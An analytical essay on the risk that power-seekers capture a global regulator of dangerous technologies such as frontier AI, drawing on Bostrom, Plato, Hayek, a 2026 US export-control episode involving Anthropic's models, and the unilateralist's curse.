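# Power-seekers and the control of global technology regulation: the risk of capture and the case for exclusion

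## What a global regulator of dangerous technology would control, and what capturing it means

Governments regulate most dangerous technology within their own borders, for example by licensing reactors, inspecting laboratories and approving drugs. Some scholars and political leaders argue that national rules are not enough for a few technologies, among them nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a disaster that began in one country would spread to others. They propose a global regime, meaning a body or set of rules with authority over a dangerous technology in all or nearly all countries. Such a regime would need great powers, which some people would want for their own purposes. Capture means gaining enough control over a regulator to turn its powers away from its stated purpose. One worry about global regimes is that the people, firms and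 states that try hardest to capture them may be those least deterred by the risk of catastrophe.

### The case for worldwide authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for such a regime. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

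His main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined history, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass are enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, sees the danger and persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Physicists who have lost their field wonder why, and some of them work it out. One publishes the discovery to show that the ban is futile, or tells a friend. Even if no American ever talks, scientists abroad make the same discovery, so a perfect ban in one country does little more than cause a delay.

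Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

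1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
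3. *Diverse motivations.* Many people and states act largely from self-interest, including a wish for money, power or status, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The limits of global governance make a single non-complying state very dangerous. Suppose 190 states each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping to a ban, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them keep to it is 0.99 to the power of 190, or about 15 per cent. If one state's breach is enough to cause a global disaster, the 189 states that complied will suffer it too.

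A lot depends on that "if". Real nuclear bombs need rare material, and only nine states had them when Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after Hiroshima. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, is somewhere between real bombs and easy ones. Training such a model takes specialised chips and a great deal of money, but the finished product is a file of numbers (the model's "weights") that can be copied. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, written in July 2026, put the leading Chinese models, which anybody can download, only months behind the American ones. An agreement among a handful of states might hold back the most advanced work for a while, but it would have to include more states as costs fell.

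Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also acknowledges that a world government could itself become a tyranny. His point about motives applies to the officials of any global regime too, since they would come from the same mixed population as everyone else, including people who want money, power and status.

*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) makes an earlier case for a global regime, based on the history of arms control. Hughes was responding to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had asked the world to give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Hughes shared Joy's fear but opposed giving up the research. He argued that the same research yields vaccines and defences, and that no complete ban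 on a technology with good uses has ever been politically feasible. He wanted transnational agencies with the power to verify that states keep their promises, and sanctions strong enough to make them do so. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had neither, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. This example shows how a weak regime fails, but it isn't evidence that a strong one would succeed, and Hughes gave no example of a strong one.

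### The powers, and their value to someone who misused them

Governments have not agreed on a charter for a global AI regulator. Existing proposals and national practice suggest that a strong regulator would hold five main powers: inspection, control over access to computing power, sanctions, emergency orders and licensing.

Inspectors would see what a laboratory is building and how well it guards its work. Anyone who captured the regulator could use that legal access to steal rivals' secrets and find their weak points. States already take this risk seriously. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections in their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s, as Hughes recounts, and in 2001 the Bush administration pulled out of talks on spot checks for biological laboratories, citing commercial secrets and the secrecy of its own biodefence research. A corrupt inspector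 could also ignore violations and certify a reckless project as safe, giving it cover it could not get elsewhere. Where a weapon is easy to make, inspecting laboratories is not enough. Bostrom thinks a general safeguard against such weapons would require real-time surveillance of everybody, which a government trying to find its opponents would want whether or not it cared about weapons.

Computing power is convenient to regulate because large AI projects need so much of it. A body that rationed chips could stop a dangerous training run before it started. It could also choose which firms and countries continue developing large AI systems. Anyone who captured the body could reserve chips for their own project, which would then have no lawful competitor. Bostrom describes a similar chokepoint in biology, where a few closely monitored providers would make DNA to order and nobody else would own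 the machines. Anyone who controlled those providers would control much of the field.

The regulator would use sanctions to enforce its other powers. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested one form of sanction at a UN summit in November 2026, saying that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Whoever captured the regulator could use a technical finding to shut out a rival economy, or could sell exemptions.

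Emergency orders are attractive because they take effect before anyone has to justify them. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that at the same summit Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that governments should be able to cut off access to AI models urgently. The case for such a power is clear when a model is breaking into banks. But an order that takes effect within hours has done most of its harm or good before a court can review it.

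Whoever can withhold a licence can ask for things in return for granting it. The best recent example is American and combines licensing with emergency power.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went to a small group of cyber-defence partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably tell who was foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern behind the order.

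The government acted under ordinary export control law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on rules that let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public notice or comment. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is far from clear that letting a foreigner use a model remotely counts as an export. According to the National Law Review, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

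The facts are still in dispute. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit.

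The government and Anthropic were also already at odds. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* relates that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models from other firms, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves spite, because an official who was honestly alarmed by the Amazon report could have signed the same letter, with the same effect. Nobody outside the government has seen enough of the reasoning to know the motive.

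On 26 June, while it still held the licence, the government let certain "trusted" American organisations have Mythos 5. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, said that he had no quarrel with safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The commerce department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for those models "and future models". Anthropic also promised officials expanded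 early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and a significant allocation of computing power, though it describes part of this as a continuation of older work. These may all be sensible things for a government to have, but they also suggest how much a company will offer while it waits for a licence.

Ten days before the letter, the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and, as R Street Institute notes, ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress now calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the arrangement covered, because the government had not published it. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle. Her test is whether the review runs as a governance process, with published thresholds,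 time limits and someone accountable, or as a "reservation of discretion", where the outcome depends on relationships. The test is useful because outsiders can apply it without guessing at motives.

Foreign users had no say in any of this, but they could switch to models from other countries. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that overtook Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. Because users have such alternatives, an American licence cannot contain a danger by itself, but the harm an American official can do with one is also limited. A worldwide licensing body would close off those alternatives, removing both the obstacle to containment and the limit on harm by officials.

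### How far governments had got by the end of 2026

No global regime for AI exists yet, but some leaders have begun to call for steps towards one. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They and the other signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international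 body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Twenty-two leaders initially signed the call for global oversight of frontier AI models, but not those of the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to remarks by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

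At the summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. By the end of the meeting, the request had softened to a call for states to "begin discussions". Gill had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

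These plans are modest when measured against the five powers. Both include some kind of independent checking, which is a weak form of inspection, but neither would let an international body license models, ration chips, punish states or issue emergency orders. For now, those powers belong to national governments, where they exist at all. Capturing an institution that can only set standards and call meetings would give someone much less power than the Commerce Department already has, but such an institution would also do much less to stop a single state that refuses to comply.

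### Capture, power-seeking and concern about catastrophe

A regulator is captured when someone controls it and diverts it from its purpose. A firm that persuades a regulator with a good argument has influenced it but not captured it. Nor is a regulator captured if it fails in its purpose by making a bad decision on its own. Diversion can also take the form of inaction. For example, an agency whose inspectors never visit a particular country is captured if that country arranged it.

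A power-seeking actor is a person, firm, movement or state that values control for its own sake, beyond what its stated aims require. Concern about catastrophe is the weight an actor gives to avoiding a global disaster when that conflicts with its other aims. This is separate from how likely the actor thinks a disaster is. For example, someone who thinks a disaster is likely may still continue dangerous work because it is lucrative.

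A small formula keeps these apart. Suppose an actor ranks outcomes by

U = A + pK − cR

where A is how well the actor's other aims are going, K is how much control the actor holds, and R is the risk of a global disaster as the actor sees it. The number p is the actor's taste for control as such, and c is its concern about catastrophe. Nothing in the algebra ties p to c. Whether people with a high p tend to have a low c is a question of fact.

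The formula also shows why behaviour is a poor guide to motive. One more unit of control changes U by ΔA + p − cΔR. Suppose an actor does not value power for its own sake, so p is zero, but believes that holding office would reduce the risk. Then ΔR is negative, −cΔR is positive, and the actor seeks the office. The more it cares about catastrophe, the harder it tries. This is structural power-seeking, behaviour that accumulates influence whatever the motive, and from outside it looks the same as seeking power for its own sake.

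In principle, an actor whose p is zero and a power-seeking one would behave differently when it is time to leave. If a successor were equally able and had the same aims, a handover would change neither A nor R. The actor whose p is zero would lose nothing by going, while the power-seeking one would lose something and find reasons to stay. In practice no successor is so exactly matched, so an incumbent can always say that the successor would do worse, and may well believe it.

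### Who might do the capturing

Economists and political scientists have mostly written about capture by industry. Hughes mentions campaign groups' complaint that the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, consults company spokesmen far more than public health advocates. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would leave the United States with no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, thirteen named advocacy, ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named companies' management of information. These are the impressions of people close to American policy and do not measure how much influence the companies really have. Most of the channels work without bribery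 or even a meeting with the regulator, and a company can do much to influence a rule before anyone drafts it by shaping what officials worry about.

A faction, meaning a party, a movement or one leader's following, may have no commercial stake in what a regulator does and simply want its enemies to suffer. Some see the June order as part of a vindictive campaign against Anthropic. If they are right, a faction used an export-control office for its own ends for nineteen days, though by the government's account the office was doing its job.

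States usually want exemption from the rules, and a government that secures it for its own laboratories can wreck a global regime without running it. With AI, capture by a state and capture by industry could easily be the same event. Guterres says that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, and a government that shields its national champion from regulation serves both its own interests and the company's.

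The regulator's own staff can also divert it without outside involvement. Officials may widen their remit, prolong an emergency because their budget depends on it, or come to treat the agency's survival as its purpose. De Mooy has a partly similar fear about the American framework, that a process built on White House discretion will become the permanent structure before anyone outside has had a say. Rules against industry ties don't prevent this, since these officials may have no such ties.

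### Four test cases

A safety advocate with no love of power could still capture the new regulator. She might campaign to lead it because she thinks the other candidates would be careless. Her concern is high, and her behaviour is structural power-seeking by definition, since she is gathering influence. But she is a power-seeking actor only if she would cling to the post when someone equally good could take it. The Finnish and Norwegian call combines safety with fair access to the benefits of AI, and Hughes wanted his regulator to spread useful technology as well as police it. If she took office under a mandate like that and refused every licence in order to bring about the relinquishment Joy had asked for, she would have turned the regime's powers away from half of its purpose. That would be capture even if she were right about the risk.

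The textbook case of capture is a firm that lobbies for licences its rivals cannot get. Most firms want control over rules because it is profitable. Such a firm would presumably accept the same profit without the licensing scheme, so under these definitions its p is near zero and its power-seeking is structural. Its lobbying becomes capture only when it has enough control to bend decisions. There is a wide grey area between honest advice and capture. In June Anthropic said that it was drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging failures of AI safeguards, that other companies were welcome to join, and that the rules should apply equally to every frontier developer. The companies know the subject better than any official does, but even if all of them are sincere, they would gain influence over the standard by which governments judge them.

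Whether a state's veto amounts to capture depends on what the veto covers. A small country may demand one because it expects a great power to capture the regime and sees no other way to protect itself. A great power could make the same demand, in the same words, to keep inspectors out of its laboratories. Offering a substitute, such as a right of appeal to an independent court, helps to distinguish these motives, because the court would protect a state against unfair treatment but not against fair inspection. A government that rejects the court and insists on the veto may be trying to avoid inspection, though it may only distrust courts. Once a state uses its veto to exempt its own dangerous projects, it has captured the regime on the point that matters most, because the regime is only as effective as its weakest control, and the veto makes that gap legal.

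The last case is a despot who sincerely fears extinction. In the formula, both his p and his c are large. He would close reckless laboratories, fund the inspectors properly and perhaps do the regime's central task better than a committee could. He would also use inspections to find dissidents and licensing to deny their organisations computing power, and he would partly believe his claim that all of this was for safety. Even if the risk of catastrophe fell under him, he would have captured the regime by the definition, because he would have diverted its powers to keeping himself in charge. A selection process that tested candidates only for their fear of global disaster would not exclude him.

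## Why those keenest to hold control may worry least about catastrophe

Despots who sincerely fear extinction may be rare. Long before anyone proposed a global regime, people suspected that those who try hardest to run a powerful institution are the least troubled by the harm it could do.

### From Plato to nanotechnology

The best-known early version of the idea is in Plato's *Republic*, from about 375 BC (Paul Shorey's translation, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*), where Socrates argues with Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric. Thrasymachus says that rulers tend their subjects as shepherds tend sheep, for profit. Socrates replies that good people want neither the money nor the honour of office, so a city must threaten them with a penalty to make them serve. The heaviest penalty is to be ruled by someone worse. In a city of only good people, he adds, everyone would compete to avoid office as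 keenly as people now compete for it.

Later in the book, in the English translation on Contextus, Socrates says that those who take office "should not be lovers of rule", because rival lovers will fight over it and destroy both themselves and the city. So Plato distrusted ambitious rulers both because they would rule for their own benefit and because the struggle for power is itself damaging.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the suspicion a modern form in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He argued that a totalitarian regime tends to bring ruthless people to the top whoever founds it, because people rise through jobs like running a concentration camp, and humane people don't do well in those jobs. He quoted another economist, Frank Knight, who thought that a person who disliked power was about as likely to end up running a collectivist state as a tender-hearted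 person was to become whipping master on a slave plantation. The argument applies only partly to a technology regulator. Inspecting laboratories takes no cruelty, but watching everybody in real time, which Bostrom thinks would be necessary to guard against the weapons that are easiest to make, might well put off people with scruples.

Hayek and Plato both described a selection effect, in which officeholders differ from other people because of who seeks and wins office. Lord Acton's saying that power tends to corrupt describes a corrupting effect, in which holding power changes officeholders. A regulator could have either problem without the other.

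Writers on nanotechnology took up the corrupting effect in the 2000s, when they tried to imagine a world regulator for molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical way of building products atom by atom. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who had founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, expected that a desktop "nanofactory" could make thousands of copies of itself within a day. Their centre told Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, that its owners could then build a surveillance system to track six billion people, or weapons far stronger than all the world's conventional forces. The centre had already called for a worldwide administrative system in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), because such a system would take time to create and the technology might arrive first.

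The same people also feared the international control they were asking for. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix thought that some form of international regulation might be necessary, but they listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers, alongside arms races and environmental damage. Phoenix's essay "The Need for Limits" addressed the worry that a system with near-absolute power could itself become corrupt. According to Foresight Institute's *Tihamer Toth-Fejel on Abuse of Power*, Toth-Fejel, a member of a space society's working group on molecular manufacturing, wrote a position paper on the abuse of power that started from Acton's warning.

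In the interview with Cascio, the centre granted that a completely closed system might prevent some accidents if nobody in power was "insanely stupid". It did not think anyone could count on that, and concluded that even a locked-down planetary dictatorship would be unsafe. It also saw a substantial danger of disastrous abuse if only a thousand people or groups had the technology and everyone else was at their mercy. These worries about power and folly would apply just as much to rulers who had not been selected for ambition.

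### Regulation as a route to power

Faggella's 2019 essay *Regulation of AI as a Means to Power* is more directly about who goes into regulation and why. It argues that the company with the most valuable data makes the best product, which wins customers, who supply more data. A few companies therefore pull ahead, and only two countries, the United States and China, can hope to dominate. An ambitious person outside those companies and countries needs another way to matter, and Faggella thinks regulation is the next best thing to innovation. Such a person can slow the leaders down, break them up, or run a body with authority over them, and can do any of these in the name of "the people".

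Faggella, who was head of research at the business research firm Emerj, bases this mostly on people he has met. Some leaders of AI ethics groups seemed sincere to him, while others admitted in private that they saw regulation as a path to prominence. He also asked an OpenAI representative whether Elon Musk would have set up the organisation to "democratize" AI if Musk had been running Google. The representative replied, "Well, probably not." From this Faggella predicted that underdogs would switch from regulation to innovation as soon as they could, and that failing innovators would start to favour regulation.

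Nobody can check the private conversations, but events provide a limited test of the general pattern. Finland and Norway, which have no hope of leading in AI, launched the 2026 call for control of frontier models, and neither the American nor the Chinese leader was among its first signatories. This fits Faggella's view, but anyone would expect the same of countries exposed to a danger they do not control. His view that the strong keep quiet has less support. Licensing can suit a company that is ahead at least as well as one that is behind, and Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has asked for rules that cover every frontier developer.

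Faggella thinks the staff of Google, OpenAI, the US defence department and the ethics groups are about equally selfish, and that each would behave like the others in their place. If so, there is no selection effect among would-be regulators, and people behave differently only because they hold different positions. He thinks weaker groups represent the majority quite well, because most people are weak too, but stop doing so when they win, as Robespierre did. He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that everyone in them is self-interested.

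### Four premises and an example

It takes a further step to get from ambition to unconcern about catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. The regime holds valuable control.
2. The more an actor values control, the more effort the actor makes to win it.
3. A bid for control can itself raise the risk of disaster.
4. Effort wins office.

The conclusion is that those who win control care less about disaster than the average person does. Premise 3 links the desire for control to concern about catastrophe. If bidding for control is dangerous, everyone who considers it must weigh the prize against the added danger. Those who fear disaster most will drop out, while the danger will do little to deter everyone else.

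An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Of 100 people, 20 value control at 10 and the other 80 at 2. Independently of how much they value control, 80 give catastrophe a weight of 100 and the other 20 give it a weight of 10. A bid uses up time, money and reputation worth 4 in total. In the notation used earlier, a person bids if p − cΔR − 4 is greater than zero, where ΔR is the change in the risk of disaster that the person expects from bidding and taking office. For simplicity, everyone assumes that their own bid would succeed and ignores their other aims. The last three columns give each person's net gain from bidding.

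| Value of control (p) | Weight on catastrophe (c) | People | Risk rises 10 points | Risk rises 5 points | Risk falls 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 16 | −4 | +1 | +16 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | +5 | +5.5 | +7 |
| 2 | 100 | 64 | −12 | −7 | +8 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | −3 | −2.5 | −1 |

If a bid adds 10 percentage points of risk, only four people bid and all of them have low concern, which fits the argument exactly. If a bid adds 5 points, the 16 people who love control but also fear disaster bid too. Four of the 20 bidders then have low concern, the same share as in the population, so bidding no longer selects for low concern. If people expect their holding office to cut the risk by 10 points, 84 of them bid, including all 80 of the worried, and the low-concern share falls below 5 per cent.

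So the conclusion depends on how bidders think their own control would change the risk. Bidders who love control and worry about catastrophe stay out only if they think they would add more than 6 points to the risk, while the threshold for the four who love control but don't worry is 60 points.

Counting bidders leaves out premise 4, because it treats them all as trying equally hard. Suppose instead that each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to the net gain in the table. In the middle case, the 16 concerned bidders have a combined gain of 16 and the four unconcerned bidders have 22, so the unconcerned win 58 per cent of the time although they are a fifth of the field. When everyone expects to reduce the risk, the unconcerned win less than 4 per cent of the time. But people who value control highly, a fifth of the population, still win about 36 per cent of the time, so the contest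 can favour those who enjoy power even when all the bidders think they are making the world safer.

The example also treats love of control and concern about catastrophe as unrelated. If personality studies showed that people who love control tend to be less concerned about catastrophe, the effect would be larger. If ten of the 20 people who love control had low concern, instead of four, half the bidders in the middle case would have low concern.

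### How well the premises hold

A regulator that could license AI models worldwide and ration chips would be far more valuable to control than the standard-setting bodies that leaders discussed in 2026. In Emerj's *The International Governance of AI*, Faggella predicts that the struggle over AI will end as a contest over "the trajectory of intelligence itself". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how a project that led the way to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) might become a de facto world government. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government starts with far more hard power and can monitor it. A regulator would be similarly weak because, without forces of its own, it could control only what the strongest states allowed. Someone who wants power over AI might therefore do better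 to run one of those states.

The second premise is almost trivially true of one person and one prize, but ambitious people can choose among several prizes. Faggella says that companies compete through innovation whenever they can and through regulation only when they must. If that is right, a weak regulator would mostly attract people who had failed to get power elsewhere, while a strong one would attract the most formidable competitors. Giving a regime enough authority to contain the danger would therefore also lead more skilled people to try to capture it. This is a problem for any plan to build a strong regime first and protect it later.

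The third premise is true of some bids and false of others. A state might speed up its own weapons or AI programme to negotiate from strength. A faction might win support by promising exemptions, or smear inspectors whose findings embarrass its backers. Rival blocs might each refuse to let the regime start work until their own candidate is in charge, leaving the technology unregulated in the meantime. In all these cases the risk rises before anyone takes office, much as Plato feared. But a scientist who applies to direct a well-established agency adds practically nothing to the risk. The premise fits the founding of a regime, or a fight over it in a crisis, much better than a routine appointment. The bidder also has to notice the danger, because concern about catastrophe does not deter people who don't realise they are causing one.

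Effort helps a candidate win a post, but often someone else makes that effort. Governments fill most senior posts in international bodies, and they may prefer a director with no ambition, who will be easier to manage. Selection would then act on governments rather than candidates. A state that cared a great deal about its own exemption and little about disaster could lobby hard for a mild and conscientious person, and tests of that person's character would find nothing wrong. Open ambition can also backfire, because a candidate who plainly wants power gives rivals a reason to unite. Critics have attacked people who work on AI safety for gathering money and influence, whatever their reasons.

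### Rulers die too

The argument requires only that power-seekers care less about extinction than other people do. Few of them can be indifferent to it, because a global catastrophe would kill the ruler along with everyone else, and even a thoroughly selfish person has reason to avoid that. But this self-interest is weaker evidence that they care as much as other people do.

The winner gets the whole benefit of control and bears a tiny part of the risk. Many people who fought for thrones accepted much more than a one in fifty chance of dying. In a world of eight billion, a one in fifty chance of killing everyone means an expected toll of about 160 million deaths. Someone who counts only their own life might take that risk, but someone who gives even modest weight to strangers' lives would refuse it.

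A ruler could also survive some catastrophes. At Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 85 per cent of the world's population is still alive, and a head of state with a bunker and private doctors could reasonably expect to be among them. Such a ruler might even end up stronger relative to everyone else. A ruler's instinct for self-preservation therefore protects the public best against extinction, and less reliably as disasters get smaller. It also does not protect against stupidity, which the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology feared.

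### When the worried seek control

A more serious objection is that people who fear catastrophe have the strongest reason to seek control. In Plato's *Republic*, the better sort of person takes office for fear of having someone worse in charge, and accepts it as a necessary evil. The safety advocate who campaigns to lead a regulator has the same reason in an extreme form. In the AI industry, people who worried about AI risk have already helped to found three of the leading laboratories. If most bidders expect to reduce the risk, as in the right-hand column of the table, the selection effect on concern reverses, and the winners will be more worried than the average person.

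This refutes the argument's conclusion for such cases, but it does not make the regime safe, because people can be deeply worried about a disaster and still be wrong about whether they are preventing it. Among people who are equally worried, those who seek control are the ones who trust their own judgement, so the contest selects for confidence. Several candidates may each be certain that the world would be safest in their hands, but at most one of them can be right.

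*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a closely related problem and shows that it can arise even among people with no selfish motives. In one example, twenty advanced nations could each release sulphate particles into the atmosphere to lower the earth's temperature. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone.

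In their model, an initiative has some true value for the common good, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates it with a random error, as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability e of wrongly judging it positive, then the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is

1 − (1 − e)^N

Suppose the errors in agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single agent will mistake the value for positive about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty. The average estimate stays accurate, but the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and that agent's estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

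Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse. If bidders' estimates of an object's value are right on average, the highest bidder has probably paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the observation that every other bidder thought the item was worth less than the winner did.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's career shows that even someone greatly concerned about catastrophe can act on mistaken estimates of risk. In 1939 Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He thought the discovery a threat to mankind and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, because he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated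 the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. It is still arguable whether he was wrong to speak in 1939.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents become less willing to act alone, which they call the principle of conformity. Agents can pool their information. They can also discount their own optimism, as shrewd bidders do at auctions, by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. Agents can also vote. With five agents and a true value of −1, a majority wrongly chooses to go ahead only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when any of the five can act alone. *rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* adds that people who learn from what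 others do or don't do are less subject to the curse. If many others could have done something and none has, that is evidence against doing it.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their view. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and a rule of conformity might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were perhaps so deferential that they benefited from some rashness. The most dangerous technologies call for further caution because any historical record of unilateral action comes from a world that survived all of it, and so can't show how often such action is fatal.

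### Where the curse applies to a regulator

The unilateralist's curse arises only when any one member of a group can act whatever the others think. The release of a dangerous AI model is such a case today, because a single laboratory can publish the weights and more careful laboratories cannot take them back. A global regime that reserved the decision to one body would end the curse for releases, which is a strong argument for such a regime. Leaving the decision to national regulators would not end it, as Bostrom and colleagues point out for international questions in general, because the country with the most favourable view would then decide for everyone.

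The curse also works in reverse. Where any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of treaties that every signatory must ratify and of the UN Security Council, where any of five states can veto a resolution. Some vetoes are selfish, but the curse would produce too many even among states that wanted only the common good. By the arithmetic above, if an emergency order has a true value of +1 and any of five members can stop it, it fails 58 per cent of the time. A regime in which each country issues its own licences and can veto emergency orders can therefore have both too many releases and too few emergency orders.

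Starting a scramble for control of the regime is another unilateral act. One state can do it by demanding control, even if all the others would have been content with a neutral director, and they may then feel obliged to compete. Premise 3 and the curse combine here, since the scramble begins when the state most confident of a good outcome thinks it worthwhile.

Winning the office is different because only one candidate can hold it, and other people usually have some say in who does. The model also assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas the value of filling an office depends heavily on who holds it. A candidate who thinks she would do better than her rivals may be correct. The auction is a closer comparison, and the size of the winner's error depends on how much candidates really differ. If real ability and errors of self-assessment vary equally, about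 half of the advantage that candidates see in themselves is real, on average.

Once somebody is in office, the curse in its strict form disappears, because there are no longer several people who could each act on their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with an arbitrary rule that the tallest member of the group decides. The rule removes the group's bias almost as well as more sophisticated methods do, though it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own mistakes. It works because height is unrelated to optimism. A contest for office, however, is likely to favour optimists, at least when the candidates are running because of the good they expect to do. A regime could therefore remove the bias from decisions about particular laboratories but reintroduce a similar one when choosing its director.

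Rules about who can vote can also favour those who worry less about catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only those capable of an action can vote on it, the vote leaves out anyone who thought it a bad idea and so never developed the capability. For example, giving votes only to states with advanced AI would exclude the countries that had held back out of caution.

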